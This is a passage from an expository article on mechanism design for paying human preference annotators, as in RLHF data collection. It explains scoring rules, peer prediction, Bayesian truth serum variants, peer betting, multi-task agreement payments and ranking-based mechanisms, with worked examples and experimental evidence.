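The instructions should describe the payment rule briefly, without a table of payoffs. Danz and colleagues found that 24.5% of reports were false with such a description, which was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no description. Healy says he would do much the same, putting the details in the instructions and nothing about payment on the answer screen. Requesters should give the full formula to anyone who asks. Few people probably will, since only one of the 60 students in the Pittsburgh experiment who saw no payoff numbers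 wanted the details. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about an incentive that works best when people don't look at it closely. The statement that honesty pays also has to be true, because annotators who work together for months will compare earnings.

Feedback should tell annotators how accurate they were rather than how much they earned on each question. If the expert agreed with an annotator on only fourteen of the twenty gold questions they marked 90%, hearing this can teach them that they may be overconfident. Hearing that they earned 19 cents on the last question and 4 cents on the one before could encourage them to look for a confidence level that makes their pay more even. Showing only a weekly bonus total would hide these amounts, though nobody has tested this with annotators.

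For many purposes, a few buttons work better than a hundred-point slider. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a probability exceeds a threshold that matters for the decision, because the payment can then differ sharply between the answers. A requester who only needs to know which comparisons to send to an expert could ask whether the annotator is at least 75% sure. The number and layout of the buttons should stay fixed throughout a project, because Zihlmann's participants shifted their answers considerably when the options changed.

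A requester can cheaply test whether a bonus is worth paying. One group of annotators would work for a flat wage, another under a scoring rule described in words, and a third with the payoffs shown on the screen, with the same total budget for each group. The gold questions would show which group was best calibrated and which agreed most often with the expert, and the time each group spent reading would show whether the bonus had increased effort.

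## The Bayesian truth serum and other single-question methods

A requester has expert answers for only a few comparisons, and for some, such as a pair of poems, there may be no useful expert answer. Other annotators' answers are easier to get, but paying annotators for agreeing with each other means that anyone who knows their opinion is unusual earns more by hiding it. Economists have found methods that avoid this problem and work on a single comparison.

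### Turning an answer into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, set out the method that gave peer prediction its name. The annotator reports only which response they prefer. The requester uses that answer to forecast another annotator's choice, then pays the first annotator by applying a proper scoring rule to the forecast.

Suppose response A always comes from a newer model and response B from an older one. On half of the comparisons, the newer model does clearly better, and 85% of careful annotators prefer A. On the other half, 45% prefer A. These percentages are from Miller and colleagues, who apply them to product reviews. Before reading anything, an annotator should expect 65% of their peers to prefer A.

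Someone who reads both responses and prefers A has some evidence that this is one of the lopsided comparisons. By Bayes' rule, they should expect a peer to choose A with probability 0.71. Someone who prefers B should lower their estimate to 0.54. The requester treats the answer "A" as a forecast of 0.71 and "B" as one of 0.54, picks a peer at random, and scores the forecast against that peer's choice. The table uses the quadratic rule and assumes that the peer is honest.

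| Annotator prefers | Annotator answers | Chance of agreeing with the peer | Expected share of the prize under peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 71% | 79.5% |
| A | B | 29% | 76.4% |
| B | B | 46% | 75.1% |
| B | A | 54% | 72.0% |

An annotator who prefers B but is paid for agreement should answer A if they expect most others to answer A. Under peer prediction they should still answer B, because the method then assigns them the forecast they actually believe. The requester does the arithmetic, so the annotator has to trust the requester to do it properly.

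Paying for effort this way is expensive. An annotator who always answers A without reading expects 76.9% of the prize, and one who reads and answers honestly expects 78.0%. If annotators value the effort of reading at 20 cents, the prize has to exceed about $18.50. Miller and colleagues prove that scaling up the payments enough always makes the effort worthwhile, and that subtracting a constant from every payment leaves the incentives unchanged. Here the requester can subtract a little under half the prize before an annotator could owe money, but the average payment is still about $5.30 per comparison.

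### Why the requester must know what annotators expect

The forecasts of 0.71 and 0.54 came from figures that a real requester would have to know. Under the quadratic rule, annotators earn the most by giving the answer whose forecast is closer to the share of peers they expect to choose A, and the halfway point between the two forecasts is 0.62. Suppose A is long and fluent in one comparison, so an annotator who prefers B still expects 65% of their peers to choose A. That annotator earns more by answering A, just as they would if paid for agreement. So annotators must share the same expectations (a common prior, in economics) before they form their own view, and the requester must know what those expectations are.

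Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people rated honestly in the past without the payment rule, the rule is unnecessary, and if they didn't, their ratings can't be used to estimate the prior. A requester could partly avoid this problem by using a small panel of annotators it already trusts, but that wouldn't make everyone else's expectations match the panel's.

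Comparisons pose a harder problem, because an annotator who reads two responses learns more than which one they like. They may also notice bullet points that irritate them but that they expect others to enjoy. Miller and colleagues compare this to an employee who has one opinion about a project and another about what the boss will think of it. No scoring rule can recover the first opinion alone when the second also predicts the boss's answer. Miller and colleagues' best remedy is to ask about each aspect separately, for instance accuracy and then style, so that the annotator's answers leave out little of what they know.

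Witkowski and Parkes propose another method that doesn't require a known prior. They ask people to forecast a peer's answer before seeing the item and again afterwards, then infer each person's own view from whether the forecast rose or fell. This works better for reviewing a hotel stay than for comparing two responses. If the responses are in random order, the first forecast is always 50%. An annotator who prefers B but expects peers to like A's bullet points will then raise their forecast for A, and the method will wrongly infer that they prefer A.

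Miller and colleagues also cover graded answers, in a limited case. Suppose an annotator's impression is a point on a continuous scale, and the requester asks only which of several steps it falls in. If there are just two underlying kinds of item, and higher impressions are always stronger evidence of the good kind, some payment scheme makes it best for the annotator to name the right step. Their proof spaces the boundaries between steps equally in terms of belief that the item is good, even if this makes the steps unequal on the impression scale. They note that other placements may work too. With their boundaries, "much better" would mean strong evidence, which is closer to confidence than to preference strength. They left open whether the result extends to more than two kinds of item.

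### Asking a second question

In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, each annotator chooses a response and predicts what share of the annotators will choose each one. Because of these predictions, the requester doesn't need to know the annotators' prior, though the annotators must still have one in common.

The payment has two parts. The information score for choosing answer k is

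ln(actual share choosing k / average predicted share for k)

where the average is a geometric mean, so for five annotators it is the fifth root of the product of their predictions. This score is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted. The prediction score is the sum, over the possible answers, of

(actual share) × ln(predicted share / actual share)

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. It is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule.

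Suppose five annotators judge one of the comparisons above. Three choose A and predict that 71% will choose A. The other two choose B and predict that 54% will choose A.

| | The three who chose A | The two who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share choosing their answer | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Average predicted share for their answer | 0.636 | 0.349 |
| Information score | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Prediction score | −0.03 | −0.01 |
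| Total | −0.09 | 0.13 |

B lost the vote, but the annotators who chose it earn more because it got more votes than the group expected. The five annotators' totals sum to zero, as they always do when the two parts of the score have equal weight.

Rewarding surprisingly common answers makes sense because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An annotator who prefers B thinks B is fairly popular and knows that those who prefer A will think it less popular. They should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate B's popularity. With the numbers above and a very large group, an annotator who prefers B expects an information score of 0.15 from answering B and −0.19 from answering A, even though they think A will probably be the more common answer. Someone with a minority view can therefore report it without expecting to lose money, which agreement pay doesn't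 allow.

The protection depends on annotators learning something about others from their own reaction. An annotator who has learned over months of work that they like shorter answers than others do won't treat their latest preference for a short answer as evidence about the group. Their prediction will be the same whichever response they prefer, so the rule gives them no reason to report their own view. Miller and colleagues handle known differences in taste by modelling types of rater, which again requires the requester to know a good deal.

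The second question is useful by itself because each prediction is a graded label, though the label estimates population share rather than preference strength.

### Groups of three

The truth serum's honesty result holds only if the group is large enough, and the required size depends on the prior, which the requester doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example in which it fails. Three annotators judge a comparison that has a 70% chance of being of a kind where 80% of annotators prefer A, and a 30% chance of being of a kind where 10% do. An annotator who prefers A expects a total score of −0.450 for saying so and 0.298 for answering B while still giving an honest prediction.

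This happens because Prelec's formula for finite groups leaves out the reports of both the annotator being scored and the person they are being compared with. In a group of three, that leaves one answer. The formula then smooths that answer to avoid shares of zero, so the "actual share" can only be a third or two thirds. People who prefer A predict that 76% will choose it, so even when the remaining annotator chooses A, the resulting share of two thirds falls short of that prediction.

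Witkowski and Parkes's robust version uses the same two questions but needs only three annotators. To score the first annotator's choice, the requester takes the second annotator's prediction for A and moves it up if the first chose A, or down if the first chose B. The size of the move is the distance from the prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The requester then scores the shifted prediction against the third annotator's choice using the quadratic rule. The first annotator's own prediction earns a separate quadratic score against the same choice.

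If the second annotator predicted 0.34, for example, the shifted prediction is 0.68 when the first annotator answers A and 0 when the first annotator answers B. The first annotator doesn't know the second's prediction, but if the first prefers A, they have a little more evidence for A than that prediction took into account. The best forecast is therefore somewhat higher than the second annotator's prediction, and the upward shift lands closer to it than the downward shift does. In the earlier example, an annotator who prefers A expects 0.79 for answering A and 0.66 for answering B, plus 0.82 for an honest prediction in either case.

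Payments are never negative, and honesty is an equilibrium for any group of three or more annotators. The method still assumes that the annotators share a common prior, and it handles only two answers, so it would work for a forced choice but not for a six-step scale. It also pays more for reading than Miller and colleagues' example did, but mostly because the two kinds of comparison differ so sharply. An annotator who reads neither response and predicts 59% for A expects 1.48 points out of 2, and one who reads and reports honestly expects 1.60. Each point would have to be worth about $1.70 to cover 20 cents of effort, which would make the average payment $2.70.

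### Simpler versions

Choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec, Riley and Tereick published in 2019, keeps the second question but drops the information score. Part of an annotator's pay depends on their own score on the second question, and the rest depends on the average score of the other people who gave the same answer to the first. In the example with the newer and older models, an annotator who prefers B believes 54% is the right prediction for A. They expect others who chose B to have predicted 54% and those who chose A to have predicted 71%, so they expect the B group to score better and have a reason to choose B. This rule is much easier to explain than a logarithm of a ratio. However, it requires other annotators to have chosen each answer, and a group of three may all choose the same one.

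Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) point out in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* that the second question can be any verifiable question, not just one about the other annotators. On a gold question, a requester could ask which poem the annotator prefers and how likely it is that the expert chose the first one. This would work only if people who share a preference made similar forecasts. Unlike a scoring rule on the forecast alone, it would let an annotator openly disagree with the expert.

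Baillon and colleagues' own method, peer betting, drops the second question. The requester announces the share of annotators expected to choose A, which serves as the price of a bet. Annotators who choose A earn the final share who chose A minus the price, and those who choose B earn the price minus that final share. With a price of 65% and a scale of one dollar, an annotator who prefers B expects a final share of 54% and so a gain of 11 cents from choosing B. One who prefers A expects to gain 6 cents from choosing A. An annotator who hasn't read the responses expects no gain from either bet. Reading them is worth 8 cents on average per dollar of scale, so a scale of $2.50 would cover 20 cents of effort, far less than the $18.50 prize under the quadratic rule.

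The requester must again supply the prior, or at least its average. This is hard to avoid. Witkowski and Parkes cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that no rule can make honesty an equilibrium if the requester asks only for the answer and doesn't know the prior. For a new comparison with the responses in random order, the natural price is 50%. At that price, an annotator who can tell which response will be popular earns the most by betting on it, so the rule becomes agreement pay.

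Peer betting also needs many annotators, and its proofs assume infinitely many. The rule counts the annotator's own answer in the final share and cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer, which stops people from profiting by all choosing the same side. With three annotators and a price of 65%, one who prefers A expects to lose 3 cents per dollar by saying so and to gain 10 cents by choosing B, even if the other two are honest. Three votes for A would have given a bet on A its best payout, but the rule cancels the bets in that case.

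### What people did when researchers used these rules

In 2012 John, Loewenstein and Prelec published a survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists in the United States, who reported whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. For some of the psychologists, the size of a donation to charity depended on their truth-serum scores. In this group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, against 0.6% of the control group. The share who admitted to stopping data collection early because the result had already appeared was 22.5%, against 15.6% of the control group, and the share who admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as predicted was 35.0%, against 27.0%. Other admissions barely differed. For example, 27.4% said they had failed to report all of a study's conditions, against 27.7% of the control group. If few people confess to things they haven't done, the higher figures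 reflect more honest answers. But as Baillon and colleagues note, the psychologists never saw how the scoring worked. They were told only that it rewarded truth-telling and came from a paper in *Science*.

Shaw, Horton and Chen's 2011 experiment is closer to annotation. About 2,000 workers on an online labor market answered questions about a website's content under more than a dozen incentive schemes, and the researchers checked the answers for accuracy. Workers were more accurate than the control group if they read a description of the truth serum or were told they would lose money for disagreeing with others. Most of the other schemes had weak effects or none. Both successful schemes combined money with a reason to think about how other people would answer. This explains the result better than their consequences for a minority view, which were opposite.

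The largest test appears in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times in private and paid them one cent for every head they reported. In the control group of 2,032 people, 43% of reported flips were tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm developed by researchers at MIT would detect truth-telling, and that the top third of scorers would receive an extra 50 cents. In this group, 47% of reported flips were tails, so the treatment removed over half of the shortfall from the 50% expected from honest reports. Raising the control group's pay to match did not have the same effect.

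Frank and colleagues paid real bonuses but kept the formula secret in case people exploited it. They concede that the mere threat of a truth detector might explain the improvement. The structure of the task supports this explanation. The truth serum relies on people's own signals being informative about other people's signals, but someone whose coin lands tails learns nothing about anyone else's coin. Once some people overreport heads, heads can even become the surprisingly common answer, and the formula would then reward people for falsely reporting it.

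Two further experiments included a group who saw a running information score beside each option. In one, about 3,000 people reported five dice rolls and earned a cent for each point. The truth-serum groups reported more honest-looking rolls than the control group, but showing the scores did not significantly improve on the description alone. In the other, about 1,900 people named their own fee, from 10 cents to a dollar, for a quiz on state capitals. Fewer people in the truth-serum groups asked for the full dollar, and those who saw scores were unusually likely to ask for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues think the 80-cent answers reveal a group of people whom ordinary surveys miss, but those people could equally have been picking whichever option had a high score next to it.

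The peer betting experiment is the only one here in which participants knew the full payment rule. Baillon and colleagues recruited 210 students in the United States through Prolific and showed them ten pairs of virtual boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A virtual coin flip had selected one box in each pair as the real one, and participants had to guess which it was. Before guessing, they could see a ball drawn from the real box, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of ones and zeros. One group earned a flat £3.25. A second gained 20 pence for each correct guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. A third gained or lost money under the peer betting rule, which the researchers explained with an example and a quiz.

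Compared with flat pay, peer betting raised the share of grids that participants counted by 14 to 16 percentage points, about two thirds of the 23-point gain from paying for accuracy, which requires a known answer. The simplest estimate of the peer-betting effect has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 5 to 27 points. People who saw a ball usually chose the box it indicated, whichever way they were paid. The experiment is good evidence that peer betting can increase effort, but the conditions favored it because the numbers on the boxes supplied the common prior and participants had no tastes of their own to report.

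A second study, with 692 students in the UK in the autumn of 2020, asked about breaches of Covid guidance, such as standing too close in a queue. The price of the bet was the previous week's rate of admissions. Peer betting raised admissions by 8 to 11 percentage points over flat pay, while showing participants the previous rate without offering the bet had no effect. When the statements said "at least twice" instead of "at least once", the bet made no difference. Nobody knows which answers were true, and some participants may have bet that the rate would rise.

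### Whether annotators could work this way

Asking annotators to predict how answers will split adds little time to long comparisons. If the prediction takes ten seconds, it adds a third to a half-minute comparison but almost nothing to one that requires reading two research reports. The number of annotators is a bigger expense. Preference datasets often have one judgment per pair, and even the robust truth serum needs three. A requester could send one comparison in ten to three people and the rest to one, without telling annotators which comparisons will be scored. That adds only 20% to the number of judgments, but the bonus on each scored comparison has to be several times as large to give the same incentive.

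Annotators probably won't understand the truth serum, but the experiments suggest they don't need to, since people became more honest or accurate after reading a sentence or two about it. However, each experiment was a single session with strangers. Annotators who work together for months will notice that those who disagree with the majority sometimes earn more, and a requester who has told them only that the rule rewards the truth will have to explain why. Miller and colleagues expected this problem and suggested that independent experts audit the system. Choice-matching would be easier to defend because its payments are easy to explain, but it needs more people per comparison.

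Before paying anyone by these rules, a requester can test the assumption behind all of them, which is that on each comparison, annotators who choose response A should predict a higher share for A than those who choose B do. To test it, the requester would pay several annotators a flat wage to choose a response and predict the split on the same few hundred comparisons. Frank and colleagues found this pattern in all their experiments, but those used coins, dice and prices. If annotators' predictions depend on the length and formatting of the responses and hardly at all on which one they prefer, a truth serum would give them almost no incentive to answer honestly.

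## Paying for agreement across several comparisons

A truth serum requires asking annotators a second question, and peer betting requires the requester to know a price in advance. But annotators judge hundreds of comparisons, so a requester can avoid both requirements by scoring several comparisons together.

### Why plain agreement fails

The simplest rule pays two annotators whenever they give the same answer. As the example with the newer and older models showed, an annotator who expects to be in the minority earns more by hiding their view. According to *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), this rule has a truthful equilibrium only if every annotator, after forming a view, expects it to be the most common one among their peers.

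Graded labels rarely meet this condition. An annotator who thinks A is "much better" might expect 20% of their peers to mark "much better" and 40% to mark "better". The annotator would then double their expected pay by marking "better". If all annotators reason this way, they stop using the ends of the scale.

Annotators can also agree without reading anything, for instance by all choosing the left-hand response. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings about a single comparison in which two annotators report only which of two answers they prefer. Any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium in this setting also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

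### A penalty for agreeing on different comparisons

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solved both problems by adding a penalty. The requester picks a comparison that two annotators both judged and pays a bonus of 1 if their answers match. The requester then takes another comparison that the first annotator judged and a different one that the second judged, and subtracts 1 if those two answers match. Neither annotator knows which comparisons will count for the bonus and which for the penalty.

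Answers to two different comparisons can match only by chance or habit, so the penalty measures how often the annotators would agree without looking at the comparisons. If both always answer A, each earns 1 − 1 = 0. If each answers A at random with probability r, their answers match with probability r² + (1 − r)² whether the comparisons are the same or different, so the average payment is again zero. It is also zero when only one annotator guesses, because a guess is as likely to match the other's answer on a different comparison as on the same one.

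The penalty also protects minority views. In the earlier example, where A always comes from a newer model, 65% of all honest answers are A. Each answer counts once toward a bonus and once toward a penalty.

| Annotator prefers | Annotator answers | Chance of a match on the same comparison | Chance of a match on a different one | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 71% | 65% | +0.06 |
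| A | B | 29% | 35% | −0.06 |
| B | B | 46% | 35% | +0.11 |
| B | A | 54% | 65% | −0.11 |

These are the same gains as in peer betting with a price of 65%, so a scale of $2.50 again covers 20 cents of effort. Here the price comes from the answers to other comparisons, so the requester doesn't have to know it. A single payment could be as low as minus $2.50. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score to prevent losses. This raises the average payment to $2.70 per comparison, $2.50 of which an annotator would get without reading anything.

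Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that one of the two answers is correct and that annotators who make an effort identify it at least half the time. They prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, even if some annotators are more accurate than others. They also prove that this equilibrium becomes essentially the only one if each comparison has even a small chance of including a trusted annotator who is honest and right more than half the time. A vendor could arrange this by having a few experts judge comparisons alongside everyone else.

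### Grades that overlap

On a graded scale, the same bonus and penalty can reward vagueness. Shnayder and colleagues show why with a table that has an entry for every pair of answers i and j:

Δ(i, j) = P(one annotator says i and the other says j on the same comparison) − P(i) × P(j)

A positive entry means the two answers occur together more often than they would by chance. Here is an invented example for a four-step scale.

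| | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A much better** | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| **A slightly better** | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| **B slightly better** | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| **B much better** | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 |

Honest annotators earn the sum of the diagonal, an average of 0.16 per comparison. If they all replace "much better" with "slightly better", they also collect the four entries of +0.01, which raises their average by a quarter to 0.20, but the requester loses all the information about preference strength.

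Annotators gain nothing by merging grades if no two different answers occur together more often than chance. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. The pattern held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with four or five.

Their correlated agreement mechanism instead counts two answers as a match if the table entry for that pair is positive, so "A much better" matches "A slightly better". The requester has to know the sign of each entry but not its size. Honest annotators collect every positive entry and no negative ones, so no joint strategy can earn more. Anyone who answers without reading still averages zero.

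In the example, annotators who merge the grades no longer earn more than honest annotators, but they earn the same amount, 0.20. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly best: no two rows and no two columns have the same pattern of signs. Here the first two rows are both plus, plus, minus, minus. They would differ if "A slightly better" also tended to occur with "B slightly better", as it might if many pairs of responses were nearly equal. So whether an annotator earns more by grading strength accurately depends on how the grades correlate, which the requester doesn't control. A requester who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports, but this takes many comparisons and gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

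### Paying by a determinant

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, designed a mechanism that doesn't require the signs. Two annotators judge the same comparisons, at least twice as many as there are possible answers. The requester splits the comparisons into two groups and, for each group, counts how often the first annotator said i while the second said j. With two possible answers, the determinant of this table of counts is

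(both said A) × (both said B) − (first said A, second said B) × (first said B, second said A)

The payment is the product of the two groups' determinants. An annotator who always answers A leaves a row of zeros in the table, so the determinant is zero. Any other misreporting strategy multiplies the expected determinant by a factor between −1 and 1, which equals −1 or 1 only if the annotator consistently relabels the answers. The product of the two groups squares this factor, so misreporting can't raise the average payment, whatever the other annotator does. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a rule dominantly truthful if it has this property and also pays strictly more for honesty than for uninformative answers when others are honest.

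The determinant can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of comparisons because it is a polynomial. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, may seem a more natural basis for payment, but *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no formula can estimate it in this way.

The determinant is a very noisy basis for pay. In the example with the newer and older models, using the minimum of four comparisons, the payment is 1, 0 or −1 and averages 0.0064. Reading four comparisons takes 80 cents of effort, so one unit would have to be worth $125 to cover this. For the four-step scale above, with its minimum of eight comparisons, one unit would have to be worth nearly $11 million. Using more comparisons greatly reduces these figures, but both annotators have to judge all of them.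 The determinant also ignores the order of the grades, so an annotator who swaps "much better" and "slightly better" throughout earns the same as an honest one.

### Using transitivity

Bonus-penalty payments, correlated agreement and the determinant mechanism all assume that comparisons are statistically alike. Before reading them, an annotator should have no way to distinguish one comparison from another, and knowing the answer to one should not help predict the answer to another. Comparisons that share a response break this assumption, because anyone who knows that X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z can guess how X will do against Z.

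Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment on this dependence. Suppose a prompt has three responses, X, Y and Z. Annotator i compares X with Y, annotator j compares Z with Y, and annotator k compares Z with X. Let s_i be 1 if i prefers X and −1 if i prefers Y. Let s_j and s_k be 1 if j and k prefer Z and −1 if they don't. Annotator i earns

s_i·s_j − s_i·s_k

which is 2, 0 or −2. If i prefers X, this is some evidence that X is strong and Y is weak. Annotator i should therefore think that Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X, and so that an honest answer is more likely to match j's answer than k's.

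For example, suppose annotators know that the three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0 but not which response has which. The table gives honest annotator i's expected payment for each possible reward of Z.

| Reward of Z | Chance that i picks the better of X and Y | Chance that Z beats the worse one | Chance that Z beats the better one | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 0.14 |
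| 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 12% | 0.14 |

The average is 0.33. An annotator who reverses every answer averages −0.33, and one who guesses averages zero. A unit of 61 cents would cover 20 cents of effort, and individual payments could range from −$1.22 to $1.22.

The theorem in *Carrot and Stick* requires strong stochastic transitivity: if X beats Y more than half the time and Y beats Z more than half the time, then X must beat Z more often than X beats Y or Y beats Z. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. With at least three responses and three annotators, honesty is a strict equilibrium, so anyone who deviates alone earns less on average. Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, honesty pays the most, tied only with everyone reversing their answers. The theorem doesn't rule out better-paid equilibria in which annotators use different strategies,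 though these would take more coordination.

Ordinary transitivity isn't enough to make honesty pay. In the paper's example, the better of two responses next to each other in quality wins 90% of the time, but the best response beats the worst only 60% of the time. An annotator who prefers X to Y should then give a third response, Z, a 45% chance of beating Y and a 55% chance of beating X, so lying pays. This could happen if the best and worst responses were so different in kind that people found them hard to compare.

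Every comparison also needs a third response, which must be compared with each of the first two. Chen, Feng and Yu show that meeting this requirement takes at most six times as many comparisons as the original plan. That would be a considerable expense for a developer who generates only two responses per prompt.

The researchers tested the rule on existing data, without paying anyone. In the sushi data, people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The researchers took 249 women of similar age and background and calculated what each would have earned, on average, over 100 random draws, each of three kinds of sushi and two other people. With their real rankings, 76% would have earned more than zero, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Among all 5,000 people in the data, 78.5% would have earned more than zero, and the payment would have averaged 0.138. The other fifth may not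 have had unusual tastes, because with only 100 draws each, chance alone would put roughly one person in six below zero even if honest answers had the same expected payment for everyone.

The data didn't fully satisfy the theorem's assumption. Among the 249 women, majority preferences were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but strongly transitive for only 69% of those sets. Honesty still paid on average, which suggests that the rule can work even when the assumption is moderately violated.

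The second dataset covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and relied on friendships instead of transitivity. The payment rewarded a person for agreeing with a friend about whether they listened to a particular artist, and penalized them for agreeing with someone who wasn't a friend. For Lady Gaga, 76% would have earned more than zero by answering honestly, with an average of 0.37. For the Beatles the average was only 0.14, perhaps because their listeners were less concentrated in groups of friends. The same formula can therefore work wherever the requester knows that one peer is more likely than another to share the annotator's view.

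### Rankings and tiers

A requester with several responses to one prompt can also ask annotators to rank them. Under the Kendall tau mechanism, from a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, an annotator earns 1 for each pair of responses that they and a peer put in the same order, and loses 1 for each pair they put in opposite orders. The mechanism is named after a standard measure of distance between rankings. With four responses there are six pairs, so two annotators who disagree only on the order of the middle two each earn 5 − 1 = 4.

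This method also pays for plain agreement, but on pairs, and it works only under a condition that removes the original problem. The researchers assume that each response has an underlying quality, and that whatever an annotator thinks of the other responses, they are more likely to perceive any two in the right order than in the wrong one. They also assume that only quality distinguishes the responses. An annotator who prefers X to Y should then always expect a peer to be more likely to agree than to disagree. Several standard models meet this condition, including one that extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings.

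Honesty then gives an annotator the best chance of reaching any level of pay, so it is best even for someone who dislikes risk. Annotators could still agree on a fixed ranking, such as the order on the screen. To prevent this, the researchers suggest shuffling the responses for each annotator and rephrasing them. Shuffling is easy, but rephrasing could change the tone or clarity that annotators are supposed to judge.

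Annotators can also sort responses into tiers, such as "accept", "borderline" and "reject". A pair earns nothing if either annotator puts both responses in the same tier, and any other pair earns 1 or −1 as before. Suppose one annotator puts P in the top tier, Q and R in the middle and S at the bottom, while a peer puts Q at the top, P and R in the middle and S at the bottom. They agree that P, Q and R each beat S, disagree about P and Q, and earn nothing for P and R or for Q and R. Each earns 2 in total, but would have earned 5 if they had sorted the responses identically.

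Of these formats, tiers come closest to a graded label, but they contain little information about preference strength. The theorem requires the requester to fix the size of each tier. Suppose four responses are worth 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0, and the requester asks for the top two and the bottom two. An honest annotator must put the 9.8 response in the same tier as the 0. Large differences are still more likely than small ones to cross a tier boundary, and with three tiers, the whole middle tier separates a top response from a bottom one. But the tiers don't show how large a gap is or how responses to different prompts compare. The payment doesn't recover this information, because it treats a pair two tiers apart the same as a pair one tier apart.

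If annotators could choose the tier sizes, they could put three good responses together and the worthless one by itself. But this payment would give them little reason to, because a tie earns nothing, while an honest ordering of the same two responses earns something on average. Annotators would therefore separate responses they considered almost equal.

Chen and colleagues simulated 25 annotators ranking 30 items. As the theory predicts, honest annotators had a better distribution of pay than those who deviated. With real sushi rankings, the advantage held over most of the range of payments. They also measured how steeply pay fell as an annotator became less accurate, relative to how much it varied by chance. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau mechanism did better on this measure than all six alternatives, including the *Carrot and Stick* payment and the determinant. Part of this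 advantage probably comes from using every pair in a ranking, and 30 items give 435 pairs. Few annotators could carefully rank 30 long responses, however. The experiments, like those in the 2024 paper, show what honest people would have earned but don't test how people would behave if they were paid.

### A proposal without proofs

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, a mechanism specifically for RLHF. Their model covers both effort and honesty and adopts the assumptions developers make when they train reward models. They define three properties a good mechanism should have: "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility", "ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility" and "effort competitiveness". In the abstract, they say only that they hope to prove their mechanism can satisfy all three, and no proof seems to have appeared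 since.

The first property may be impossible to achieve if it means that no uninformative equilibria exist. Shnayder and colleagues cite a result by Waggoner and Chen that peer prediction always has at least one uninformative equilibrium. A more modest aim is to make such equilibria pay less than honesty, which the earlier mechanisms do under their assumptions.

### When annotators want different things

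Most of these guarantees depend on annotators having a common standard. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume a correct answer, and Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe the requirement more generally as a positive correlation between any two annotators. *Carrot and Stick* assumes that it doesn't matter which annotator judges a pair. The Kendall tau mechanism lets annotators differ only in how accurately they perceive the same underlying quality.

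Suppose instead that 70% of annotators like detailed responses and 30% like brief ones, and that everybody knows this. Each comparison offers one of each, in random order. Two answers to different comparisons then match half the time, so on average the bonus-penalty rule pays the same as plain agreement minus a half. An annotator who likes brief responses earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 by saying so and 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 by pretending to like detail. In the *Carrot and Stick* example, if 30% of annotators had exactly the opposite rewards from the rest, an honest member of the minority would average −0.13 and a dishonest one +0.13. New annotators may not know they are in the minority, but they could learn it from a few months of poor bonuses.

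Differing tastes can give even the majority a reason to lie. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a classic example, the Condorcet paradox, to criticize ordinary reward models. In its simplest form, a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Every individual is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the *Carrot and Stick* payment, an annotator who prefers A to B is in the majority but expects to lose 0.67 by saying so, because C usually loses to B and beats A, the opposite of what the rule assumes. Such cycles may be rare in practice, since even the sushi data, where tastes surely differ, contained none among the majority preferences of the 249 women.

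Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge the problem with the example of people who buy new technology early and those who buy it late, who want opposite things from a phone. They consider a common standard reasonable for judging the quality of language models' responses, but less reasonable for political opinions. A common standard seems right for factual errors, but a developer also needs annotators' judgments on tone, tact and contested values. Ghafouri and colleagues consider differing interpretations common in such value judgments. If most annotators take "helpful" to mean "informative", paying for agreement will penalize the minority who take it to mean "comforting", however carefully they read.

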